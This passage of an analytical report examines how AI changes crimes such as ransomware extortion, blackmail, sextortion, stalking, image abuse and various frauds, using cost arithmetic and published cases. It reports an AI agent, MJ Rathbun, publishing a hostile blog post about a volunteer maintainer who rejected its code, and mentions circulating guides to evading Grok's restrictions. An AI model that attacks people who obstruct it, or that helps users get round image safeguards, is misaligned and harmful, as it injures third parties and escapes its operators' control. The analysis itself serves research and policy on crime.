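A victim who refuses to pay may see the data published, and so may one who pays. Suppose publication would cost the victim *L*. Let *p* be the chance of publication after a refusal and *r* the chance after payment. The most it is worth paying is then

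*L* × (*p* − *r*)

A hypothetical company would lose $1 million if its files were published. It thinks the chance of publication is 80% if it refuses to pay and 10% if it pays, so it should pay at most $700,000. If an AI model finds files that would double the loss, that limit rises to $1.4 million. But if the company thinks the chance of publication is still 70% after it pays, the limit is only $100,000, or $200,000 with the more damaging files. If it thinks payment makes no difference, it has no reason to pay the extortionist anything, however embarrassing the files are.

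AI can raise *L* by finding more damaging material, and *p* by proving that the gang really has the files. Such proof is useful because bluffing is easy. Rapid7's *Fake BianLian ransomware letters in circulation* (2025) describes matching paper letters that several businesses received in 2025, supposedly from the ransomware group BianLian, with a payment address that had no apparent connection to the group. AI can't lower *r*, because no demonstration can prove that a criminal has kept no copy. A decryption key is different, since the victim can ask to see it work on a sample file.

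Paying a ransom does not guarantee that stolen data will be deleted. When police took down the LockBit group in February 2024, they found data that victims had paid the group to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes the case of Klue, a market-intelligence company from which a group called Icarus stole customer records in June 2026. Icarus reportedly received a ransom to delete the records. A different group then produced samples of the same data and demanded another payment.

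The ransomware gang CL0P's campaigns show how disbelief among victims can undermine extortion that depends on volume. The gang repeatedly found a flaw in a widely used product, stole data from every organisation it could reach, and sent them all demands. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* estimates that close to 25% of more than 100 victims paid in 2021. In the MOVEit campaign of 2023, about 2.5% of 2,000 to 3,000 victims paid. The 2023 campaign therefore had at least 20 times as many victims but perhaps only two or three times as many payments. In 2024 several hundred organisations were affected, and Coveware recorded no payments.

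CL0P could never have read the files of 3,000 organisations by hand. If it had been able to, it might have targeted its threats better and made more money, but its 2025 campaign against users of Oracle's business software suggests the improvement would have been modest. Conditions for extortion should have been ideal, because the data was sensitive and most victims couldn't work out what the gang had taken. Yet the campaign was among the least profitable Coveware had seen.

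Some threats still work. The average payment in Coveware's cases rose by 176% in the second quarter of 2026, to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. A few very large payments, mainly from law firms that the Silent Ransom group had robbed, pulled up the average. For a firm that keeps other people's secrets, *L* is so large that even a small reduction in risk may be worth paying for. The group gets in by telephoning staff and pretending to be technical support, and has sent people into offices to use the computers. So the biggest recent payments went to one of the most labour-intensive operations. AI might take over the telephone calls, but the office visits would still need a person.

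Victims' distrust should be hardest on beginners, whom AI helps most, because they lack an established gang's record of what it did after earlier payments. One-person and very small operations made up 17% of Coveware's cases that quarter, up from 13% in the previous one. For data theft from organisations, the bottleneck is now the victim's belief that paying will help, since cryptocurrency already gives gangs a way to receive the money.

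### Searching ordinary people's messages

Companies have lawyers and negotiators to advise them against paying, but a person with a secret usually has nobody, since asking for advice means telling someone. Blackmailers have mostly left ordinary people alone because finding their secrets takes a lot of reading.

To test how far AI changes this, Carlini and colleagues used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave a language model all the emails each employee had sent or received and prompted it to describe the people that employee wrote to. Without any hint about what to look for, it identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague. No single email stated this, so the model had to infer it from his discussing groceries with one woman and secret meetings with another.

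Only one of the models tested could reliably find blackmail material in the emails, and running it on all of them would have cost several thousand dollars. If the bill was $3,000, reading cost $20 a person, and the full amount yielded one usable secret. If one in five people blackmailed this way paid, each would have to pay $15,000 just to cover the reading. At that price, a school caretaker would not be a profitable target. If reading cost a hundredth as much, or 20 cents a person, a payment of $150 would cover it.

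A fall of that size is quite possible. Carlini and colleagues found that a small model from 2024 was over 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 was at its 2023 launch, and better at picking passwords out of the same emails. They ran their experiment in early 2025, and cheaper models can probably do the harder task by now. However, the Enron emails have been public for over 20 years, so the model's training data may have included them or discussion of them.

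Other kinds of material gave mixed results. In 540 photographs on one researcher's phone, models found relatives' dates of birth and medical details from an invoice. A search of 680 recordings of Enron phone calls cost at most $15 and found three conversations that incriminated the company. But in a search of a million random images from the web, the model flagged 210 as financially sensitive, and only 12 were. At about a cent an image, each correct find cost over $800. Searching is profitable when the offender already has a victim's private files, which someone still has to steal.

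The experiment stopped at finding the secret, so how many people would pay is unknown. Real offenders have begun using AI to sort stolen data. In another case in Anthropic's report, someone used it to analyse the output of password-stealing software and profile the victims. A blackmailer can prove he has a man's messages by quoting them to him. Like a company, the man can't be sure that paying once will end the demands, but he has to decide alone and may pay just to delay his wife finding out.

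### Sextortion without an image from the victim

In the usual form of financial sextortion, the offender poses as an attractive stranger, gets the victim to send a sexual image, and then threatens to show it to family and friends. Many victims are teenage boys. The offender's labour goes into the conversation before the image arrives, and most targets drop out at that stage because they know not to send one.

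Image generators let an offender skip that conversation. In June 2023 the FBI warned that offenders were turning ordinary photographs from social media into sexual images and using them for extortion. The offence was already growing fast, mostly without fake images. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child exploitation in the United States, received 10,731 reports of financial sextortion in 2022 and 26,718 in 2023. In a 2024 analysis of such reports by NCMEC and the charity Thorn, 11% of those that explained how the offender got the images involved fake or otherwise inauthentic ones. That share of the 2023 total would be about 2,900 reports, while reports rose by nearly 16,000 that year. Image generators have improved a great deal since, so the share could be much higher now.

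Whether fabrication pays depends on how many people give in to a fake. Suppose an offender approaches 1,000 people, 20 send an image and half of those pay, which makes ten payments. With fabricated images the offender can threaten all 1,000 without any conversation first, and makes the same money if one in 100 pays. The victim knows the image is false, but that may be little comfort to a 15-year-old who expects classmates to believe it. As fakes become familiar, classmates should become more doubtful, and people with real images in circulation will be able to call those fake too. In the terms used above, *L* should shrink for everyone, though probably not quickly enough for the teenagers who get these threats in the meantime. (Many people make such images with no demand for money, and for them none of this arithmetic applies.)

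Doubt that paying will prevent publication limits sextortion less than it limits data theft from companies, because a frightened child is unlikely to estimate the chance of publication after payment and has no incident-response firm to do it for them. Collecting the money is a tighter limit on sextortion, because most teenagers have very little and the offender has to take it through gift cards or accounts that a payment company can block. But this limits the offender's income more than it limits the harm. In the example, the number of people who receive a threat rises from 20 to 1,000 while the offender's income stays the same.

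## Harassment, stalking and sexual image abuse

In 2019, University College London brought together 31 people from universities, companies, police and government for two days to judge which crimes AI might make worse. Their ranking, which the organisers published in 2020, put AI-assisted stalking in the lowest group. Greatrix writes in *AI enabled future crime* that stalking ranked low because, although it is extremely damaging to individuals, it "could not operate at scale".

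Stalking is limited partly by labour and partly by motive. Watching somebody, writing to them and turning other people against them can take up all of a stalker's spare time, and a stalker usually wants one particular person. AI can do this work without changing the motive, so it should mostly lead to more abuse of the same victim. People who humiliate strangers for fun don't much mind who the victim is, so AI can help them target many more people.

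These offenders do not need to make money. They stop when they run out of time, get bored or become afraid of the police, whereas a fraudster stops approaching people when the expected gain no longer covers the cost. Harassers used to have to persuade others to join in if they wanted to do more than one person could, and many people refuse. Software can write messages in dozens of different voices, read everything a victim posts, fabricate images and draft plausible complaints to an employer without anyone else agreeing to help.

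A harasser who uses software to write his messages still needs accounts to send them from. In an invented example, a man spends five hours a week harassing someone on a social network. Each message takes him three minutes to write, each new account takes 15 minutes to open, and the network blocks an account after ten messages. He sends about 67 messages a week. If software writes them, he can spend all his time opening accounts and send 200. If the network blocks each account after two messages, he sends about 29 by hand and 40 with software, so quick blocking removes most of the advantage.

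### Stalking with chatbots

A Massachusetts man pleaded guilty in 2025 to stalking several women. He had harassed one of them, a university professor, for years, and late in that period he set up chatbots that posed as her. The chatbots held sexual conversations with strangers, gave out her home address and invited people to visit.

Stalkers had impersonated victims in this way before, on dating sites and in classified advertisements, but they had to answer each stranger themselves, whereas the chatbots answered at any hour. The chatbots also removed the need to find willing helpers, because the strangers didn't know they were taking part in a crime. The 2020 judgement partly holds up, since AI didn't lead this man to stalk thousands of women. But it seems too reassuring, because a victim has just as much to fear from strangers at the door even if the method works on only one person at a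 time.

In December 2025, prosecutors in Pittsburgh charged a man with stalking more than ten women in several states. They said he treated ChatGPT as a therapist and best friend, and that its replies encouraged him to continue. If so, the chatbot may have helped him persist, though it saved him no work. This is only an accusation, and someone who stalks women across several states is probably persistent already.

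There is less evidence for continuous monitoring by AI. Spyware and cheap location trackers already let stalkers follow someone all day with almost no effort, so a model that reads the victim's posts may add less than expected.

### An agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a man it had come across by chance. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to the code, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

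The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the operator's statement and the file of instructions that gave the agent its personality. The operator claimed to have supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and not to have read the attack before it appeared. The instructions called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right. They didn't tell it to harass anyone or include any of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days.

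Both sides have given first-hand accounts, although nobody can check the operator's. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person pretended to be an agent at 5%. The agent's behaviour supports the first explanation. It worked for 59 hours without a break, produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them, and later apologised, which a troll would have had little reason to do. Some caution is still sensible. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that humans were behind much of the supposedly remarkable AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

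If Shambaugh is right, the case had a victim but no motivated offender, although routine activity theory holds that every crime requires one. The number of similar attacks would then depend on how many people run agents carelessly and how often someone obstructs an agent, and hardly at all on how many people want to hurt someone.

Shambaugh also worries about deliberate use. He argues that a malicious person who could previously ruin a few lives at a time could affect thousands with a hundred agents. He bases this forecast on one agent and one victim, and doesn't consider whether attackers could get enough accounts or whether audiences would keep paying attention. About a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post, which is some evidence that such attacks can persuade people. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story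 using quotations that a second AI system had invented and attributed to him, although nobody involved had a quarrel with him. The site withdrew the article, but by then the false quotations had entered the public record.

### Harassment bots

The forum study by Hughes and colleagues offers less evidence of harassment by bots than the University of Strathclyde's announcement of the study suggests. The announcement listed "social media bots used for harassment and fraud" among the most successful criminal uses of AI. The study reports clear signs of automated misogynist harassment, but its example is a forum user who sold fake nude images, which is a different activity from running bots.

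In an anonymous comment under one of Shambaugh's posts, a reader said they had deleted a social media page after a stalker targeted it with 300 bots that had the reader's personal details and were programmed to send insults. The comment may be untrue or exaggerated, but it describes what one would expect if insults took no effort to write and one person could pass for a crowd to drive a victim off a platform.

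### Fabricated nude images

Someone who makes fake nude images can easily have many victims. In a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, published by the charity Thorn in 2025, 6% said someone had made such an image of them and 2% admitted making one. Taken literally, that is three victims for every offender, but offenders have reason to lie and some victims never find out.

The forum seller who charged a dollar a picture in 2023 also sold packs of up to 90 at a discount, so he evidently expected some customers to want dozens. Hughes and colleagues see such services as a sign that safeguards on ordinary AI models were working, because otherwise nobody would have paid. They suggest tracking these prices over time to measure how well safeguards work. This would be a rough measure, because prices could also fall if unrestricted image software became easier to use.

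At the end of 2025, making fake sexual images became free for anyone with an account on X, Elon Musk's social network. X's chatbot, Grok, edited photographs on request and posted the results publicly. A user could reply to a woman's picture of herself by asking Grok to undress her, and the fake would appear underneath. Offenders previously had to find a photograph, alter it, publish it and get people to look. Now a one-sentence request did nearly all of this, and the victim was likely to see the result.

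The New York Times (2026) tried to measure what followed by classifying 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January with AI models and checking a selection by hand. Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and judged 12,995 of them to be sexualised, including 101 of children. If those proportions held for all 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children.

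The estimate for children is imprecise because the sample included only 101 cases. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, although 23,000 is the middle of this range.

The total of 3 million also includes images that harmed nobody. CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, and Musk reposted a picture of himself in a bikini. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or try to establish consent. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found a similar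 pattern in a separate sample of over 20,000 images, where 53% contained people in minimal clothing and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

The Guardian reported on a smaller study of the requests themselves, in which a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts. Nearly three-quarters asked for images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added without their consent. Users also coached one another on how to word requests. A few hundred posts can't be used to correct an estimate in the millions, and nobody knows how many different people were in the pictures. A few thousand women might each have appeared hundreds of times, or hundreds of thousands might have appeared once or twice.

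Even so, this is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether sexual image abuse is labour-limited. At the forum seller's best price, 80 cents a picture, 3 million pictures would have cost $2.4 million, which X's users are very unlikely to have paid. But other things changed besides the price. The images were public, so people copied each other. Joining in looked like a joke, and the network's owner seemed to be enjoying it. Some users may also have switched from private "nudification" apps, which would make the increase look larger than it was.

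X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating publicly. The dozens that journalists found can't be compared with the millions estimated from a sample, so these figures don't show how much the restrictions reduced the abuse. They probably reduced it a good deal, since they ended the public replies that had made it so easy. A later version of Grok refused all 120 times in Squire's test of marketplace fraud, so its maker can certainly build a model that refuses.

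Website owners outside X have found another way to victimise many people at once. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures and similar material. The search found 46 women and four men. The headline finding is that one in six women members is "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, but most of these women are only associated with it. Manipulated images of eight women, about one woman member in 35, were online at the time.

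A larger number of members, 22, had what Shultz and colleagues call a gateway page, which shows the politician's name and a biography or portrait next to a link to an app for making nude images. Visitors make the images, so the site owner doesn't have to. Software can produce these pages for every politician in Europe as easily as for one, and the owner doesn't need to know who the politicians are.

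### Hoax emergency calls

Swatting is reporting an invented emergency, such as a shooting or hostage-taking, so that armed police go to the victim's address. A Californian teenager admitted making more than 375 hoax and threatening calls between August 2022 and January 2024, some for paying customers, and received a four-year prison sentence in 2025. Vice reported in 2023 that Torswats, an online account that journalists later linked to him, used a computer-generated voice.

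He made about five calls a week. Even if each had taken an hour, he would have had time for many more, so something other than time was limiting him, perhaps a shortage of customers or the fear of getting caught. A synthetic voice reduces that fear by disguising the caller, but software that reads typed text aloud is decades old and doesn't require a language model. A language model could, however, answer an emergency operator's questions without a person typing. The test calls by Figueiredo and colleagues cost 39 cents each in 2024, so money would not be much of an obstacle.

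Labour therefore seems to limit hoax calls only weakly. They could still increase if AI enabled people who had been too nervous to speak to an operator, and even a small increase would matter because every call risks a shooting and takes police away from real emergencies. A single caller may be responsible for hundreds of incidents, so one arrest can prevent many.

### Why the counts are poor

Police usually record repeated stalking of one victim by the same person as a single offence, whether the stalker sent 20 messages or 20,000. If AI mainly increases the amount of abuse each victim receives, crime figures could stay flat while victims' lives got much worse. Many cases of fabricated images never reach the police, because victims don't know the images exist or are too ashamed to report them.

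Hotline figures can overstate the growth in AI-generated abuse images. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it had gathered to train AI models. The Amazon reports concern real images that were already online, so they don't measure how many offenders used AI to make new ones.

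Changes in the law also affect the number of recorded crimes. A British act passed in 2025 made it a crime to create or request an intimate image of somebody without their consent, according to Compliance Week's *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* (2026). Before that, the offence was sharing such an image or threatening to. Police may now record offences they previously had no category for, so a rise in recorded crime would not prove that the behaviour had become more common.

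### What the law covers

Britain regulates platforms as well as individuals. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate image abuse, and act to prevent it. The regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026 and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on 14 October, with no provisional finding. By then Ofcom had dropped the part about children's access to pornography, at least temporarily, to concentrate on illegal content. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

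In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. According to Shultz and colleagues, both countries now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. Shultz and colleagues also object that removal rules apply only after the harm is done and leave victims to find and report the images. An offender who can make a new image in seconds can easily post more before the old ones are removed.

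The EU has gone further in restricting the tools. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems whose purpose is to create such images, systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent their creation, and the use of AI systems to create them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*. However, the ban on use applies only to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting for personal, non-professional reasons. A teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate therefore seems to fall outside the ban, though national criminal law may apply. Since August the EU has also required labels on deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but labels do little to help a victim whose classmates already know the picture is fake.

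Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban. X already had a duty to assess the risks of its service, but it did not mention Grok in any of its three annual reports, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse images a low risk. The European Commission's investigation was still unresolved when the ban took effect.

Stalking and hoax calls have needed fewer new laws. American prosecutors charged the man who used the chatbots under existing stalking law, because he had set out to torment somebody. MJ Rathbun's operator would be harder to charge under such laws, which generally require intent. The operator says the agent chose the victim and wrote the attack while the operator wasn't paying attention.

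## False claims, theft, drugs and money laundering compared

Fraud, extortion and harassment mostly involve writing or talking to somebody, which language models do cheaply. False insurance claims, burglaries and drug sales take much less conversation. If AI raises crime by making writing and conversation cheaper, it should raise these offences less.

### What experts expected in 2019

At the University College London workshop that put stalking near the bottom of its list, participants worked in small mixed groups to rate many crimes on four criteria: harm to victims or society, the offender's profit (money or any other aim), how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to defeat. They placed the crimes on a grid with one space at each end and four in the middle, so they could give only a few crimes extreme ratings.

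The organisers averaged the groups' ratings for each crime, then added harm to profit and achievability to difficulty of defeat. The lower of the two sums became the overall score, so a crime ranked high only if it was both damaging and likely to succeed. The ranking officially had 18 categories, although the published descriptions cover 20.

The six crimes ranked highest were fake audio and video of real people, driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and fake news written by AI. Saved labour was one reason for ranking at least three of them so high. Tailored phishing required research on each recipient, blackmail was profitable only if finding the evidence cost less than the victim would pay, and terrorists with driverless cars would not have to recruit drivers. Small burglar robots that climb in through letterboxes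 ranked low because each could do only local damage and a cage behind the letterbox would stop it.

The workshop's ranking anticipated only some of the AI-enabled crime that followed. CETaS's *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), a report for British police and security agencies, found AI-enabled crime accelerating most clearly in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. The workshop had foreseen the phishing, but had no separate category for romance scams or abuse images. It ranked forgery last. The participants were thinking of art and music, and reasonably doubted that a machine could produce a painting that would fool an auction house. They had no category for fake photographs made to fool insurers, which is an easier task.

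A larger exercise gave a very different list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The five they rated most severe were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Fraud's absence from the top five is weak evidence about whether fraud will grow, because the top of the severity scale meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Neither exercise asked which crimes were limited by labour, so the rankings are better evidence of what worried experts than of which crimes cheap labour would increase.

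### False insurance claims

Companies now accept photographs of many things they once wanted to see in person. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) lists passports, cheques, receipts and damaged cars. A photograph of a wrecked car used to be fairly good evidence because faking one required getting a car and wrecking it, but an image generator can now produce the picture without that work.

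The British insurer Aviva (2026) identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, or about £12,700 each. It says a growing number of claims, particularly for vehicles, came with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, but doesn't say how many. The total was a record, but it can't be compared with earlier years because it was the first to include Direct Line, a rival that Aviva had bought.

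In Aviva's more useful figures, which exclude Direct Line, the value of detected motor fraud rose by 39%. Fraudsters moved away from staged collisions towards exaggerating damage, repair costs and injuries. Cheap fake images would encourage that move, but fraudsters could already exaggerate repair bills without AI, and higher repair costs would also raise the value of claims.

Staging a collision takes a lot of work, and the fraud can still be exposed afterwards. In one case Aviva describes, fraudsters deliberately caused a crash and claimed £470,000, but video showed that none of the witnesses in court had been there. Someone who invents the damage with an image generator needs no crash and perhaps no witnesses. They still need an insurance policy and a car, and the insurer can ask to inspect the car. A household that reports its fifth accident of the year will also attract attention, even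 if the pictures are convincing.

Inspection works less well for small claims. If sending somebody to look costs £100, an insurer has little reason to check a claim for £80. Shops have the same problem with refunds, since collecting a broken £30 lamp may cost more than the lamp. Fabricated evidence should therefore be most useful for small claims. Refund fraud is then limited by how many customer accounts can ask for refunds before the shop grows suspicious.

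### Ghost students

In American student-aid fraud, criminals use stolen or invented identities to enrol at colleges, usually in online courses, and apply for government aid. The Associated Press, quoted on Slashdot, described chatbots that join online classes and stay just long enough to collect the money. These fake enrolments, which colleges call ghost students, also fill up courses, so real students can't get the classes they need to graduate.

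A fraudster can fill in a ghost student's application in perhaps an hour, but then has to make the student look real for weeks. For illustration, if each ghost student had to produce two hours of coursework a week, one person working 40 hours a week could keep 20 enrolled, whereas software that wrote the coursework could keep hundreds enrolled. This fraud therefore seems to be limited by labour, even though it involves hardly any conversation with a victim.

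The U.S. Department of Education (2025) said it had stopped $1 billion in attempted aid fraud since January 2025, some of it by "AI bots pretending to be students". Campus Reform's *Department of Education stopped $1 billion in student aid fraud* reports that investigators also found nearly $90 million already paid out wrongly, including more than $40 million to bots posing as students and more than $30 million to dead people. These figures don't measure how much language models contributed, because a "bot" may be just a program that fills in forms.

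Weaker checks may also explain the growth in fraud. In the U.S. Department of Education's *U.S. Secretary of Education Linda McMahon Issues Statement*, McMahon accuses the previous administration of switching off nearly every fraud check. She has a political reason to say so, but if she is even partly right, the fraud could have grown without labour becoming cheaper. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, and the published totals can't separate their effects.

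Identity checks remain an obstacle to student aid fraud. Since April 2026, applicants the system flags as high-risk have had to show government identification and pass a live camera check, according to Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Initiates Student Aid Fraud Detection Tool* (2026). By June, the Education Department credited the new screening with stopping more than $100 million in fraud.

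*Potential Fraud Involving FAFSA from Dependent Students with Unusual Parent Data* (2026), from the Education Department's inspector general (ED OIG), describes suspicious activity in which the same parent information appeared on several students' aid forms. Software can fill in any number of forms, but each one needs plausible family details. The offenders may have reused parent information because they didn't have enough of it, or they may just have been careless.

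### False identities for accounts and jobs

People who open accounts in false names have to get past similar checks. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), from a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, describes sellers who use AI to make identity packages with passports, proof of address and lawyers' letters. Other sellers offer false faces for the live camera check. One charges about $3,000 for a year's package, or about $10 per account for a customer who opens 300. The software does the forger's skilled work and removes the need to find somebody to sit in front of the camera.

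TRM says these services are common on high-level criminal forums, which may be why Hughes and colleagues found no AI cash-out services on the open forums they studied. But TRM sells products to companies that fear false identities, and it doesn't report how many accounts offenders have opened with the packages. An offender may also have to pass the camera check again after opening an account, for example if an exchange freezes suspicious funds.

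North Korea uses false identities to get its IT workers remote jobs abroad, which bring in wages and sometimes a chance to steal from the employer. According to TRM Labs, the workers use AI to invent identities, improve stolen photographs and get through video interviews. Anthropic's August 2025 report described North Korean workers who also seemed to need Claude to write code and communicate professionally in English. Training someone to do both used to take years, so AI saves a great deal of skilled labour here.

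But the employer usually wants to send the new worker a laptop. In July 2025, a federal court in Washington sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept the companies' laptops running in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme brought in over $17 million. AI can write the CV and much of the code, but a person still has to receive the laptop and plug it in.

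TRM attributes about $600 million, or 61%, of the cryptocurrency stolen in the first half of 2026 to North Korea. That figure is poor evidence about job fraud. Nearly all the money came from two thefts in April. Both relied on deceiving people, but TRM doesn't say that a hired IT worker was involved in either.

Some impostors still pay a person to do the talking. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) found an advertisement offering a native English speaker $60 an hour to impersonate somebody in job interviews and daily team meetings. No evidence connects the advertisement to North Korea. The offer of $1,800 for 30 hours of work suggests that fake faces and voices were not reliable enough for daily meetings in February 2026.

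### Burglary, stolen cars and drugs

A burglar's hours are labour too, but AI can't supply most of them. If software takes over a share *s* of the working time an offence requires, the same offender can commit at most

1/(1 − *s*)

times as many offences. Suppose a burglary takes four hours, of which choosing the house and advertising the stolen goods take half an hour. Then *s* is one-eighth, and a burglar who hands over those tasks can commit at most 14% more burglaries. For a fraud in which conversation takes 90% of the time, the limit is ten times as many. Either offender may reach some other limit first.

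Writing out the crime scripts shows why cheap text and images do so little for some offences:

| Offence | Steps AI can help with | Steps that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | Choosing a house, advertising the goods | Getting in, searching, carrying things away |
| Vehicle theft | Producing false papers, advertising the car | Taking, hiding and altering the car |
| Courier fraud | Telephoning the victim | Collecting cash or gold from the victim |
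| Online drug sales | Making product pictures, answering customers | Obtaining, storing and delivering the drugs |
| Money laundering | Forging identity papers, recruiting mules | Keeping accounts open long enough to move the money |

Courier fraud combines telephone fraud with a visit to the victim's home. The U.S. Department of Justice warns that the government will never tell people to buy gold bullion or hand money to a courier who comes to their home. In an invented example, a caller spends three hours on each victim and a courier spends two. If each works 40 hours a week, the caller can deceive about 13 victims and the courier can visit 20. Software that made the calls would raise the weekly number of victims from 13 to 20, but the group would need another courier to go beyond that.

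Physical collection also gives the police somebody to look for. ROCU's *Two suspected fraudsters arrested after cross-border strikes* (2026) reports that British officers arrested two men after a courier fraud. A group that defrauded more victims this way would have to send couriers to more doorsteps, with a risk of arrest each time.

Online drug dealers have found few uses for AI, mostly in marketing. TRM Labs found AI-generated product pictures and logos on drug markets, but no evidence of AI being used to make drugs, launder the proceeds or cash out. It mentions a fear that AI could help chemists design new synthetic drugs, but has not observed this. TRM sells protection against AI-enabled crime, so it has an incentive to find a lot of it, which makes its finding of so little fairly believable. But TRM traces cryptocurrency, so it cannot track street sales made in cash.

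AI may even make it harder to sell drugs. Buyers warn one another about markets that look as if AI built them, because they expect such sites to be insecure. They caught one seller using AI-generated pictures that didn't match the drugs he sent, and now tell each other that a photograph no longer proves a seller has the product. Photographs used to provide a little trust between people who can't sue each other, but now that anyone can generate one in seconds, sellers who do have the drugs need another way to prove it.

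### Turning stolen money into ordinary money

AI adds little to the movement of stolen cryptocurrency because ordinary software already automates most of it. TRM has not seen AI used in that stage of ransomware cases. It places the bottleneck at converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money, because exchanges ask customers to identify themselves and somebody's bank account has to receive the payment. This fits the JadePuffer case, in which an agent broke into a system but its first payment demand gave the victim no means of recovery.

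One advertisement in Mehta and Deshkumar's collection gives a possible price for such accounts. It offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform, which they consider typical of money-mule recruitment. The advertisement attracted 35 applications, but nobody knows whether any applicant handed over an account.

If an account costs $150 and can receive two payments before a bank or exchange blocks it, each payment costs $75 to receive. That is less than 4% of a $2,000 fraud, but more than twice the $35 that the dishonest furniture seller in Squire's test asked hesitant buyers for. If forged identities reduced the cost of an account to $20, each payment would cost $10 to receive, and the $35 fraud might become profitable. Small frauds could therefore benefit more from cheaper accounts than from any further fall in the price of conversation.

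However, an account in an invented name may not last as long as a real person's account with years of ordinary spending. If the bank blocked it before the first payment cleared, it would be worthless. Offenders can also use AI to recruit more real mules, since recruitment is mostly advertising and chat. In the formula from the start of the report, this would turn spare hours, *H*, into extra accounts, *A*. But it uses up people, because a mule is not much use for the next fraud once the bank has closed their account.

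### Could AI agents hire people?

Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that fairly simple AI agents can now commit physical crimes by hiring workers through online labour platforms. For example, an agent that can't carry a television out of a house might pay somebody who can. If Krook is right, the physical steps in a crime script no longer protect people from such agents.

Krook also worries that nobody would be guilty. Under the innocent-agent principle, a worker who delivers a parcel without knowing its criminal purpose commits no crime. Software can't have criminal intent in law, and the person who started it may have asked only for something legal. Krook proposes strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent, for users and workers who ignore commonly known risks. That might make workers more careful, but it could also punish someone who didn't know a parcel's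 criminal purpose.

AI agents can already hire people for such work through RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 and lists more than 787,000 profiles. In one of its first jobs, an agent asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30.

Mehta and Deshkumar studied 303 advertisements from the site's first two weeks. The median pay was $25 per worker. Of the advertisements, 99 came through software connections rather than the ordinary website, though a person could have been behind any of them. One account posted 20 advertisements with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation.

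Mehta and Deshkumar independently judged which advertisements were abusive. Their six categories contain 35 cases, although they give 51 elsewhere in the paper. Some advertisers wanted people to open email accounts in bulk or follow strangers on social media. One asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face, but only 14 of the advertisements were for work at a particular place. Most of the abuse would supply accounts and false popularity to online schemes rather than labour for physical crimes such as burglary.

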